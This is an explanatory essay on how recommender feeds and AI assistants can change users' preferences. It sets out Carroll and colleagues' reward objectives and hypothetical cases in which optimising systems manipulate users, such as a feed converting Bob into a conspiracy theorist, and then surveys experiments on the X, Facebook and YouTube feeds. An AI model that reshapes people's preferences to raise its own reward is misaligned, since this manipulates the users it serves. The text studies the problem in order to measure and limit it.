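Kanwal and Tran accept that the right baseline depends on the context. It might be a system that intervenes as little as possible or, in education, a human tutor. But an inspiring tutor changes her pupils more than a dull one does, so using her as the baseline would allow software more influence. To choose between them, we have to decide how much a tutor ought to change people. Engineers who train or simulate such systems also need a baseline, and they face the same moral question even if they treat it as a technical one.

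Even if we treat life without the product as the neutral choice, we have to decide whether other people go without it too, as with the girl who got a tablet at three. If we compare Maya with someone in a world without any feeds, we have to guess what that world would be like. If we compare her with someone in the world as it is, we allow the app to change her as much as everything else does.

Where people's existing preferences are bad, a limit on influence can help to preserve them. Suppose Friedman's obedient wife starts asking an AI assistant for household advice, and the conversations gradually lead her to question whether wives should obey their husbands. A year later, she no longer wants to be obedient. This is a large shift from what she would otherwise have wanted, and it might exceed the limit. An assistant that helped her to obey slightly more happily would stay well within it.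 Kanwal and Tran concede that a no-intervention baseline is not enough where people's existing preferences reflect harms such as discrimination, addiction or violence, and that intervention may then be needed to preserve their agency. But to recognise these cases, we have to judge which preferences are good for people, and limiting influence was appealing partly because it seemed to avoid such judgements.

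The fox's case raises the same difficulty. If someone brought him a ladder, he would probably want the grapes again. That would be an induced preference change compared with a world in which he never had a ladder, so it would use up part of the influence budget of whoever brought it.

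## What an optimising system does under each answer

A company that has chosen one of these answers still has to turn it into an instruction that software can follow. For a system that learns by trial and error, the instruction is a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes. The system is trained to maximise its score and does whatever scores best, which may include things nobody had in mind when they chose the rule. In the paper that introduced the example of Alice and her fast food, Carroll and colleagues also worked out what a perfect optimiser would do under eight such rules.

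### A model of a user who can change

Engineers usually describe this kind of learning as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state s, the system takes an action a, the world moves to a new state s′, and a reward function R(s, a, s′) scores the step. A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy has the highest expected total score over H steps. H is the optimisation horizon, the number of future steps the system counts when it chooses an action.

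In the usual version R never changes. Carroll and colleagues let it change by adding θ, which stands for everything in the user's mind that affects how she scores a step, including her beliefs and moods as well as her preferences. The system's action now affects both the world and the user, so the model needs the probability of each combination of the two at the next step:

T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

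Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′). The same prank clip can therefore have two scores, one based on Maya's preferences when she installed the app and one based on her preferences six months later. The model includes both reward functions but doesn't specify which one the system should maximise.

Carroll and colleagues argue that an engineer can't avoid the choice by treating Maya's preferences as one more part of the state, even though this would leave a single reward function. Scoring each step by the preferences Maya has at that step is itself one of the contested answers, and under any other scoring rule somebody still has to decide how to use her preferences. They prove that the problem reduces to an ordinary one once somebody has decided whose scores count, but that decision can't be derived from the mathematics.

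### Bob and the conspiracy videos

Bob's feed can show him conspiracy videos or leave him alone. Showing him one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and leaving him alone for a step returns him to his original views. He scores the two actions differently depending on which views he holds:

| | Score by Bob's original preferences | Score by his changed preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Leave him alone | +10 | −100 |
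| Show conspiracy videos | −100 | +100 |

With his original views, Bob never wants to see conspiracy videos, even if he comes to believe them, but once he is a conspiracy theorist, he always wants to see them, even if he stops believing them.

Suppose he starts with his original views. Real-time reward scores each step by the preferences Bob has at the start of that step. Initial reward scores every step by the preferences he had at the very beginning, and final reward scores every step, including the earliest, by the preferences he ends up with. The totals are:

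| Horizon | Policy | Real-time | Initial | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | Leave him alone | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 step | Show videos | −100 | −100 | 100 |
| 2 steps | Leave him alone | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 steps | Show videos | 0 | −200 | 200 |
| 3 steps | Leave him alone | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 3 steps | Show videos | 100 | −300 | 300 |

No mixture of the two actions beats the better policy in any of these cases. Under real-time reward, the first conspiracy video scores −100 because Bob still hates it, but every later one scores 100. Over two steps the total is zero, so the system does better to leave him alone. Over three steps, it earns 100 by making him a conspiracy theorist, compared with 30 for leaving him alone. Under final reward, the system does better to change him even in a single step, because Bob's preferences after watching the video determine its score. Under initial reward,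 the system leaves him alone.

A system has an influence incentive when it scores higher by changing the user than by leaving the user unchanged. By Carroll and colleagues' definition, the incentive exists if, under every best policy, the user's preferences would develop differently than if the system had done nothing. This includes side effects, so the system doesn't have to be trying to change anyone.

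A defender of real-time reward might object that the example is rigged, because if Bob really thought it terrible to become a conspiracy theorist, he should score the first video at minus a million, and no realistic number of later videos would offset that score. Carroll and colleagues answer that if the original Bob may exaggerate his scores to prevent the change, the later Bob may exaggerate his to bring it about, and neither has any reason to stop exaggerating.

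Their reply points to a deeper problem, which Pettigrew's weighted average of selves also faces. Real-time reward adds up scores from different states of mind as though they were on the same scale. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a person scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Once influenced, she scores them at 25 and 20, so she still prefers being left alone by five points. Leaving her alone for three steps earns 15, while influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. A system that maximises real-time reward would therefore influence her, even though she never wants it to. Someone who cares only about how people feel might accept this if everything now feels better to her. But if she has only started giving higher scores, the extra 30 points don't reflect any benefit to her.

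### The same numbers with a different story

Carroll and colleagues also describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling through bad news. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. Tired Diana scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once she has exercised and feels energetic, she scores a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she is tired.

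These numbers are the same as Bob's, so the two cases are mathematically identical, as the paper notes. A system that maximises real-time reward over three steps nudges Diana and converts Bob, while one that maximises initial reward leaves them both alone. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the feed to leave Bob alone, but no rule based only on the scores and how actions change them can do both.

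One could answer that the numbers leave out relevant facts. Exercise improves Diana's health, and she may have hired the trainer to push her, whereas the feed misleads Bob. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description might separate the two cases, but they doubt that designers could gather every morally relevant fact and express it as a score for a system that has to handle thousands of unforeseen situations. Much of the difference between Diana and Bob lies in how the change comes about, which supports limiting how a system may change people. A measure of distance isn't enough, because their preferences move equally far.

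### Eight objectives

The table gives all eight rules. In it, r(θ, t) stands for R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), the score that someone with preferences θ gives to step t, and P₀ is the probability of an event if the system did nothing. Except in the last row, the system maximises the expected value of the formula.

| Objective | Formula | Motive | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ r(θₜ, t) | The person living through a moment should judge it | It can pay to turn people into high scorers |
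| Final reward | Σ r(θ_H, t) | People judge best in retrospect | Only the last self counts, so any change that wins its approval is allowed |
| Initial reward | Σ r(θ₀, t) | A system that ignores later preferences gains nothing by altering them | Lock-in, and sometimes a change that leaves the person unhappy |
| Natural shifts reward | Σₜ Σ_θ P₀(θₜ = θ) · r(θ, t) | People should be free to change as they would have anyway | No credit for helping people improve further, and the system may still change them |
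| Constrained real-time reward | Σ r(θₜ, t), using only policies under which preferences develop as they would under P₀ | Banning influence makes real-time reward safe | It often permits little besides inaction |
| Myopic reward | r(θₜ, t) for the current step only | A system that ignores the future can't plan to change anyone | Some influence pays at once, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | Σ r(θ*, t) for one chosen θ* | One set of preferences is the right one | Somebody has to choose it |
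| ParetoUD | Every reachable θ scores the policy at least as high as inaction, and no other such policy improves one θ's total without lowering another's | The system should change people only when all their possible selves gain | It often permits only inaction |

Initial reward comes closest to serving the preferences people had before. But it uses the preferences a user has when engineers learn them, which may not be the day she adopts the product. If the company behind Maya's app first learned her preferences in the sixth month, initial reward would keep serving her post-adoption preferences. The model also has trouble representing Schelling's hotel guest, who asks for a room without a television when he doesn't want his later wish to watch a film to prevail, and for a room with one when he does. Carroll and colleagues list the reason as a limitation: the model's reward functions score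 actions and outcomes, but don't directly score changes from one set of preferences to another.

Natural shifts reward matches the counterfactual version of the same view, and shares its uncertainty about what would happen without the product.

Final reward resembles serving the preferences people have afterwards, though the case for that view doesn't require judging the whole period from its last moment. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings comes close to final reward, because people rate an answer after it has had a chance to persuade them. Real-time reward fits a designer who updates Maya's "current preferences" every night. Feeds that maximise engagement over a long horizon roughly resemble it, though a click isn't a preference. Real-time reward also resembles Sugden's person who takes responsibility for each of his choices, but Sugden counts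 opportunities rather than satisfaction.

Privileged reward fits most naturally with serving what people endorse on reflection. Carroll and colleagues connect it with ideal observers and with an old proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky to serve the preferences people would have if they knew more and thought faster. Nobody ever reaches that state of mind, so engineers can't collect scores from anyone in it. Privileged reward matches welfare even less closely, because health can be good for Maya whether or not any possible version of her would score it highly.

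Constrained real-time reward amounts to an influence budget of zero. It limits how much the system changes people, whereas most tests of acceptable influence concern how it changes them. Myopic reward is also a limit, although it restricts what the system considers rather than what it may do. ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability") extends the idea of relying on changes that earlier and later selves both approve. It is more demanding than the test of this kind that Pettigrew proposed for nudges, because it also considers the views of selves that the person could become but never does.

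### How serving first-day preferences can change a person

Optimising initial reward left Bob alone only because he started with views that opposed the videos. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will show him conspiracy videos for ever. If he has a small chance at each step of returning to his original views by himself, the system would convert him back each time, even though he would by then be asking it not to. This is lock-in, which means holding a person to one set of preferences by blocking later changes of mind. Learning his preferences again every month might not help, since he would usually want more conspiracy videos at that point. Carroll and colleagues expect the same of a therapy chatbot that learns on the first day that its user approves of his own unhealthy habits of thought.

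Optimising for initial reward can also move people away from their initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt Parfit's example of the would-be poet. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, but he does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him, but he would then become a poet and find that he hates it. By Derek's initial preferences, the best policy is to push him into poetry and keep him there, so the assistant does both. From then on he scores every step at −10. However low that score was, the assistant would make the same choice, because initial reward counts only his initial preferences.

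This may not be a failure, since Derek said he wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy, and he became one. An assistant that talked him out of it might have disrespected the ambition that mattered most to him. But that argument justifies the first push better than the later ones. Carroll and colleagues object to keeping a person constantly dissatisfied for the sake of a goal he no longer has, and someone who has tried poetry and wants to stop has learned something his younger self didn't know.

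The counterfactual standard does no better here. Without the assistant, Derek would have gone on dreaming of poetry and never tried it, so his natural preferences would have stayed as they were. A system that optimises the natural shifts reward therefore also pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. Judging a product by what people would have wanted without it can mean relying on an ambition that lasted only because they never tested it.

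In another of the paper's examples, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always falls one unit short of his target. An assistant that serves his initial preferences can make him anxious about dehydration until his target rises to three. He then drinks two, which gets the best possible score, 0, under his initial preferences. But the anxious Charlie scores two units at −5, so by his own judgement he is worse off than when he drank one and scored it at −1. Carroll and colleagues admit that the example is a little implausible, but people do something similar when they set their clocks ten minutes fast.

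The effect of each rule on a user's freedom is easier to see in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game that Carroll and colleagues discuss as a thought experiment. A human and a robot put onions into pots and carry soups to a counter. The human comes to enjoy whichever task she does more. Each onion she adds moves her preferences halfway towards caring only about onions, and each soup she delivers moves them halfway towards caring only about deliveries. A finished soup is worth 25 points and needs three onions and one delivery. A player who cares only about deliveries can get at most 25 + 1 = 26 points a soup, while one who cares only about onions can get 25 + 3 = 28.

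Suppose the player starts out caring only about deliveries. Under real-time reward, the robot has an incentive to block her way to the plates until she gives up, starts on the onions and comes to like them. Under initial reward, it has an incentive to keep her away from the onions in case she comes to like them, even if she only wants to drop one into a pot as she passes. A player who knew nothing about the reward functions would find the two cases much the same, because the robot would be standing in her way in both.

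### How far ahead the system looks

Bob's feed started to convert him when its horizon reached three steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result about real-time reward. It applies when a person has two possible sets of preferences and can't return to the first after switching to the second, and when chance plays no part in the outcomes of actions. If the system can earn a higher long-run average reward per step after the switch than it could without it, then every best policy causes the switch whenever the horizon is long enough.

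The proof compares a one-off loss with a gain that grows at every step. Changing a user may lose points at first, but her higher average score afterwards eventually makes up for the loss, however small the improvement. Suppose the first step scores −100 instead of 10 if the system changes her, and she then scores each later step at 11 instead of 10. The system does better by changing her if it plans at least 112 steps ahead, which is less than four months at one recommendation a day.

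The theorem shows that designers can't rely on the reward lost in changing people to protect them from a system that looks far enough ahead. The change isn't necessarily bad. A music app might lead Tom to opera because he enjoys each evening more as an opera lover. The theorem also doesn't show that a real system would discover the policy, since that could take far more data and exploration than the system has.

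An obvious remedy is to keep the horizon short, which can work because a system can't learn a twenty-step plan if it counts results from only the first five steps. But a system with a short horizon can also miss harm that comes later. In Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example, a misleading headline gets a click now but makes the user trust later recommendations less.

Suppose, using invented scores, that a trusting user gives an honest item 5 and clickbait 8. Clickbait makes her disillusioned, and she then gives honest items 1 and clickbait 2 until an honest item restores her trust. A system that looks one step ahead always picks clickbait, since 8 beats 5 and 2 beats 1, so it earns 8 once and then 2 every time after that. A system that looks two steps ahead and replans at each step always shows her an honest item and earns 5 every time. Carroll and colleagues say that YouTube tried looking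 further ahead partly to avoid clickbait, and they describe the test as successful.

A longer horizon may make other kinds of influence worthwhile. The system that has learned not to annoy Maya with clickbait may now be able to discover that a nightly habit produces gains over several months. Carroll and colleagues present this as a possibility and say it is an open question whether real feeds have found such strategies. Lengthening the horizon also doesn't consistently encourage or discourage any one kind of influence. In an example they constructed, changing the user is worthwhile only at horizons from 6 to 15 steps. At shorter horizons the drawbacks outweigh the benefits, and at longer ones the benefits run out.

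Designers may not even know how far ahead their system looks. In 2016 YouTube picked each video by its predicted effect on watch time for the whole session. This looks short-sighted, because the system makes one choice at a time and plans nothing. But suppose the company repeatedly does the following:

1. It trains a model to predict total watch time after each possible recommendation.
2. It recommends whichever video has the highest prediction.
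3. It records what happens and trains the model again.

The next round of predictions will reflect both how people respond to the new recommendations and what the system shows them afterwards. Carroll and colleagues prove that, if the predictions are accurate enough, repeating this process leads to the same policy as planning for the whole session. They conclude that the true horizon of such a feed may be the longest period covered by any of its predictions, such as whether a user will still be active next month.

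This matters because few feeds may use long-horizon planning openly. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, describe reinforcement learning, the usual method for training systems that plan this way, as still largely experimental in recommenders. But that is little reassurance if the argument about retraining holds in practice, because some ordinary feeds then aren't short-sighted. Carroll and colleagues list reasons why the argument might not hold: predictions are rough, audiences change, and companies filter and rearrange the results before anyone sees them.

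### Why the cautious objective so often does nothing

Since no horizon is safe, Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD to allow helpful influence without deciding which self is right. The system may follow a policy only if it scores at least as high as inaction under every set of preferences the user could reach. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that can't be improved for one self without making it worse for another.

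The rule works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher but would be glad to be either. After taking up one career, Taylor would prefer it to the other, but would still think the other better than staying undecided. The assistant may therefore encourage Taylor towards either career, although the rule doesn't help it choose between them.

In most cases, the person's different sets of preferences agree less. Under Bob's original preferences, three steps of being left alone are worth 30 in total, and each conspiracy video lowers that total by 110, which rules out every policy that includes one. Diana's preferences when she is tired rule out the nudges in the same way. Derek's possible future preferences, under which he would hate being a poet, rule out any help with that ambition, although he will never have them if the assistant does nothing. ParetoUD picks inaction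 in four of the five main examples that Carroll and colleagues work through, counting ordinary news as inaction in the clickbait case.

The number of vetoes grows with the system's power over the user. If a feed could turn Maya into a person who despises cooking, that person would rate a cooking lesson as worse than nothing, so the feed may not show Maya the lessons she installed it for. This holds even if the feed would never have changed her in that way. A weaker feed that couldn't produce such a person could show her the lessons. Excluding selves that only manipulation could produce would require someone to define manipulation, and the rule's main attraction was that it avoided this.

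Charlie and his water are the exception among the five cases. Under ParetoUD, the assistant may make him anxious, because every possible Charlie would rather drink two units than one. Each compares the amounts of water by his own fixed standard, so none of them counts the harm of becoming more anxious. A policy can therefore satisfy every possible self and still leave the actual person feeling worse. Carroll and colleagues mark this result as hard to assess.

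They suggest that if only inaction passes the test, designers should consider whether to build the system at all. That advice is sensible for a conspiracy feed but too strict for a personal trainer. They don't expect to find a formula that settles such cases, but they think acceptable trade-offs are still possible because people often manage to help each other without one.

### Penalising shifts in a simulated feed

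In these examples, the effect of each action on the user is known, but a real company would have to estimate it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to do so in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, using the kind of records a feed already keeps of which items it showed people and which they picked.

Their method trains a neural network to predict a user's next choice from her history. The network can't go straight from history to choice. It first has to estimate her current preferences, and an assumed rule then turns those preferences into a prediction:

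P(choosing x) ∝ (share of x in the list) × exp(β · x·u)

Here u represents her preferences, x represents an item, and x·u measures how well the item matches her preferences. The larger β is, the more reliably she picks what she likes best. If the predicted choices fit her actual choices, the estimated preferences are at least consistent with her behaviour.

To predict how a new recommender would change a user's preferences, the researchers let the recommender pick a list, then use the network to simulate her choice, add that choice to her history and repeat. A related procedure estimates what a long-standing user wanted at the start, then simulates how her preferences would have developed with a different recommender. A company could use it to estimate Maya's counterfactual preferences from six months of records, but the estimate would be only as good as the evidence in those records of what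 she wanted on the first day.

The method then needs a baseline. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would compare each user with someone who could see all the available content and fully control how her tastes developed. No such person exists, so they use a recommender that picks items at random, and call the resulting changes "natural preference shifts". But a random feed isn't neutral. In their simulation, users' tastes drifted while using it too, in the opposite direction from those of users whose recommenders maximised engagement.

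The penalty is built into what the system maximises:

engagement by current preferences + ν₁ × engagement by initial preferences + ν₂ × engagement by natural preferences

All three terms score the items the user actually picked. The second measures how much she would have valued them with the preferences she started with, and the third with those she would have developed with the random feed. The main experiments weighted the three terms equally. In the later paper's vocabulary, this combines real-time, initial and natural shifts reward, so the system scores lower if the items suit only the preferences it has produced in her.

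The researchers tested this on simulated users, whose preferences they could read directly. These preferences lay on a circle and started near 130 degrees. The researchers made users' choices more predictable around 80 and 270 degrees. A system can get more engagement from predictable users, so this rewarded it for moving their preferences there. The table shows total engagement, averaged over 1,000 simulated runs, for systems trained with full access to these users.

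| Engagement measured by | Long horizon, no penalty | Long horizon, penalty | Short horizon, no penalty | Short horizon, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences the system induced | 7.49 | 5.28 | 5.71 | 6.20 |
| Initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 | 1.99 | 3.61 |
| Natural preferences | −1.09 | 4.57 | 2.01 | 3.10 |
| Sum | 6.33 | 16.05 | 9.69 | 12.90 |

The long-horizon system without a penalty did best by the measure that companies normally use. Its users were highly engaged with items that had slightly negative value by their initial preferences. With the penalty, engagement by induced preferences fell from 7.49 to 5.28, while engagement by initial preferences rose from −0.08 to 6.21. The fall is about 30 per cent, which the paper calls slight, but few companies would willingly give up that much engagement. The short-horizon system without a penalty also shifted users' preferences,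 though by less.

The penalised systems were trained to maximise the sum, so its rise shows only that the training worked. It doesn't show that the sum is a good measure of what users ought to get, and the equal weights have no particular justification. The later paper also gives reason to doubt two of the sum's three terms. Derek's initial and natural preferences both favour a life of poetry, so both would reward the assistant that made him miserable.

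In practice a company would also have to train and judge its system with estimated users rather than the true ones. When the researchers did this, the penalty still worked, raising the true sum from 3.36 to 15.52. The estimates ranked the two systems correctly but overrated the one without the penalty, putting its sum at 7.17, more than twice the true figure. In another case, the estimated engagement by natural preferences was 2.05 when the true figure was −1.09. So a company might be able to use the method to find which of two recommenders changes people less, but it could also mistake a harmful recommender for a harmless one.

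Simulated users can't show that real feeds shift preferences, or by how much. These users followed a model from economics in which people adopt preferences that are convenient to have, and the researchers set up the environment so that manipulation would be rewarded. Real users might not choose the way the researchers assumed, although the network coped fairly well in a test with one wrong rule for how people choose. Predicting clicks more accurately wouldn't show whether the assumed rule is right, since we can't tell from Maya's 90 minutes whether she wants them. The researchers could check their estimates only because they had written the simulated users' preferences.

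## Do social media feeds change what people want, and do users approve?

Researchers can't read real users' preferences directly, as they could with simulated users, so the evidence on real feeds comes from experiments and surveys. In a typical experiment, researchers change the feeds of some randomly chosen users and leave everyone else's alone. The two groups start out alike, so the users whose feeds stayed the same show roughly what the others would have done and thought without the change.

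Most of the large experiments measured political attitudes, such as users' opinions of a war or a party, because the researchers were interested in polarization. An attitude isn't quite a preference. Maya could come to want more pranks without changing her mind about politics, or the reverse. What people watch is also different from what they want, because a feed can change what they watch just by changing what it puts at the top. So the experiments on attitudes show whether feeds can change people's minds at all, but that is only part of our question.

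### Turning X's algorithm on and off

In the summer of 2023, users of X could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which showed only posts from accounts they followed, newest first. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid American users to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, about three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could study the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

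The table shows the results for all four groups, in per cent.

| | Stayed on chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed on algorithm | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Calls investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

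People who switched the algorithm on ended up with more conservative views than those who stayed on the chronological feed. On an index of all the questions about policy and current news, the difference was 0.12 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). That would move someone from the middle of a group of 100 people past about five of the others. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these outcomes. Neither switch affected which party people identified with, or affective polarization, the difference between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one.

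The likely cause is what the algorithm showed people. It made posts from political activists 27 per cent more common and posts from news organisations 58 per cent less common than in the chronological feed. It also favoured conservative posts over liberal ones.

Gauthier and colleagues conclude that the algorithm's effects persist after people switch it off. But nobody in the experiment switched it on and then off again, and the researchers measured attitudes to policy and current events only once, at the end. They infer persistence partly from the accounts people followed. Those who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts would also appear in a chronological feed. The researchers found that these people's chronological feeds would contain 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. The table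 also fits this explanation, since the three groups with recent experience of the algorithm have similar views and the fourth group's views differ.

However, people had chosen their original feeds. Those on the chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and more likely to use X for serious news. Adjusting for such differences didn't remove the contrast between switching the algorithm on and switching it off, but Gauthier and colleagues accept that the groups may differ in ways they couldn't measure, such as how much control people like to have. Long-standing users of the algorithm may also have held their views before they started using it.

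Following an account is the outcome in this experiment that comes closest to a preference about what to read, but it doesn't show whether the algorithm created a new taste or served an existing one.

### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

Earlier experiments had found no political effects. During the 2020 American election, academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, on three-month trials with users who had agreed to take part. Meta couldn't block publication of the results. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) describe one trial in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, in which they gave some users chronological feeds. One hypothesis was that this would reduce polarization on political issues, according to Tech Policy Press's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

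Replacing the usual feed with a chronological one changed what people saw and how long they stayed. New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (2023) reports in *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* that participants with the usual feed spent 73 per cent more time a day on the platforms than the average monthly user. Those with the chronological feed spent 37 per cent more, which is about a fifth less time than the usual-feed group. On Facebook, the chronological feed made uncivil posts 43 per cent less common but posts from untrustworthy sources 69 per cent more common. After three months, Guess and colleagues found no significant difference in polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

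Another trial left the algorithm on but changed what it favoured. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) studied 23,377 people and, for some of them, ranked posts lower in the feed if they came from friends, groups and pages that shared the user's political leaning. Like-minded sources supplied 36.2 per cent of what these users saw, compared with 53.7 per cent for the control group. None of eight measures of attitudes changed detectably, and the trial was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each. The largest political effects on X were about that size, so the Facebook trial could have missed effects somewhat smaller than those.

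Nyhan and colleagues also found some evidence that users' taste for like-minded posts persisted after their feeds showed fewer of them. Users engaged with fewer such posts in total but became more likely to engage with each one they saw. Perhaps they wanted these posts as much as before and so engaged more readily with those that remained. The remaining posts may also have been the most appealing ones.

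### An imitation of YouTube

For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues built a site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, viewers chose the next from four recommendations. For some viewers, two of the four took the same side as the video they had just watched, and for others, three did. Across four experiments with 8,883 people, the average session lasted about 23 minutes.

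The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Conservatives who received them chose liberal videos 12 percentage points less often than conservatives with balanced recommendations, and liberals who received them chose liberal videos 6 points more often than liberals with balanced recommendations. But people picking at random would also have shifted by about 12 points, because the slanted list contained more videos from one side. The change in viewing could therefore have happened without any change in taste. Viewers did have tastes of their own, since with either list they chose videos from their own side 4 to 5 points more often than chance would predict.

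The slanted recommendations hardly changed attitudes. In one experiment, they made conservatives 0.03 more conservative on a scale from 0 to 1, and moderates who began with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative. The researchers found almost no other effects, although most of the experiments could reliably detect effects as small as 0.02 to 0.04. The first video, which the researchers chose, had a larger effect on moderates than the recommendations that followed. A fourth experiment, in which some people watched a fixed series of increasingly extreme videos, didn't change the overall conclusion.

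Liu and colleagues stress that they can't rule out effects from months or years of viewing, or effects on a few vulnerable people. Their results count against the popular idea that YouTube's recommendations quickly radicalise large numbers of viewers, but provide much less evidence about whether six months of clips could change what Maya wants.

### Why these results may not conflict

In experiments on both X and Facebook, taking an algorithm away from people who already used it did little to change their political attitudes. The Facebook trials all changed the feeds of people who already used the platform. If a feed has most of its effect when people first start to use it, those trials came years too late to observe it. If researchers took Maya's app away after six months and she still wanted 40 minutes of clips a day, they couldn't conclude that the app had never affected her.

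Leaving a platform may affect people more than changing its feed, because they also stop seeing posts from the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues use this to explain why people who left Facebook for a month in 2018 became less polarized, while people who stayed on it but had the feed algorithm turned off in 2020 did not.

The length of a trial matters too, and 23 minutes is very short. But length can't explain why the trial of X's algorithm found effects and the Facebook trials didn't, since the Facebook trials lasted nearly twice as long. The type of post being moved may matter more. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2024) moved posts expressing hostility between parties up or down people's X feeds for a week. This changed affective polarization by an amount they compare to about three years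 of its normal change, though they measured it the day after the trial ended and don't know how long it lasted. Nyhan and colleagues moved everything from like-minded sources, including holiday photos, and political posts made up only about 7 per cent of what the typical Facebook user saw. Moving the most hostile posts for a week may be a stronger treatment than moving all posts from like-minded sources for three months.

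The studies also measured different outcomes. Most people have supported the same party for years, but in 2023 many would still have been forming a view of the investigations into Trump. Gauthier and colleagues found effects only on newer opinions like these, which the Facebook trials mostly didn't measure. X's algorithm also favoured one side, and it seems to have affected mostly Republicans and independents, so a feed that promoted both sides equally might have had a different result.

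Finally, all these trials compare people who live in the same society. Suppose the app has made everyone in Maya's town want ten more minutes of clips a day, two because of their own feeds and eight because their friends talk about the clips and share them. If researchers take only Maya off the feed, they will find an effect of about two minutes, because her friends will still talk about the clips and send them to her. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) describes an experiment called MusicLab, which found group effects that a study of one listener at a time would have missed. People listened to unknown songs, which the site ranked by how often earlier visitors had downloaded them. A few songs became far more popular than the rest, but the winners varied widely even under identical conditions, and a song's quality was a poor guide to its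 success.

The timing of a trial may also affect its result. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates a switch to a chronological feed, assuming that users follow anyone they retweeted in the previous month. The switch increased engagement instead of reducing it in about a third of the months. A simulation based on retweets is weaker evidence than an experiment, but it is a reason not to generalise from one summer's results.

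These studies clearly show that feeds change what people consume. Starting to use X's algorithmic feed probably also changed some opinions slightly. It is still largely unknown whether feeds change people's tastes, because hardly anyone has measured tastes separately from what the feed shows people.

### A month without Facebook

Users might approve of their current habits, whether or not a feed led to them. One way to find out is to ask how much they would need to be paid to stop. In 2018, for *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), the economists Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow asked 2,743 Facebook users how much they would need to be paid to stay off Facebook for the four weeks before the American midterm elections. The typical answer was around $100. The economists then paid a random selection of those who had asked for less than $102 to deactivate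 their accounts.

Those who left Facebook gained about an hour a day and spent some of it with friends and family. They also reported slightly higher well-being, by about 0.09 standard deviations. Once free to return, they used Facebook about a fifth less than the control group and asked for somewhat less money to leave again.

The first price measures a post-adoption preference, because these people had used Facebook for years. The drop in price after a month away is only a hint of their counterfactual preferences, since someone who takes a month off is very different from someone who never joined. The drop may also reflect learning. A person who expected to feel cut off and then enjoyed the break would ask for less the next time, even if her tastes hadn't changed. The experiment also excluded the people who valued Facebook most, so it doesn't show how a month away would have affected them.

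Allcott, Gentzkow and many colleagues ran a larger version before the 2020 election, with about 20,000 Facebook users and 16,000 Instagram users, some of whom left for six weeks. Gauthier and colleagues note that leaving reduced reported net votes for Trump, but the effect didn't meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance. In 2025 Allcott and colleagues reported that emotional state improved by 0.06 standard deviations among people who left Facebook and 0.04 among those who left Instagram. These gains are a little smaller than the one in 2018, but the comparison isn't exact because the 2020 control group also left for the first week. They are evidence about whether the platforms are good for people, but they don't show that people would rather be without them.

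### Habits and self-control

Maya says she would choose 40 minutes a day but watches for 90. She might watch longer out of habit, or because she can't stick to her plans, or both. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Lena Song tried to measure these two causes separately by tracking how long about 2,000 Android phone users spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

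To test for habits, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut their use of these apps over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, it was still 19 minutes a day lower than in the control group. If people had no habits, we would expect them to return immediately to their old level of use, unless the break had taught them something about how they liked to spend their time. This part of the study measures a lasting change in use, but it doesn't show whether people wanted the apps less or had just lost the habit of opening them.

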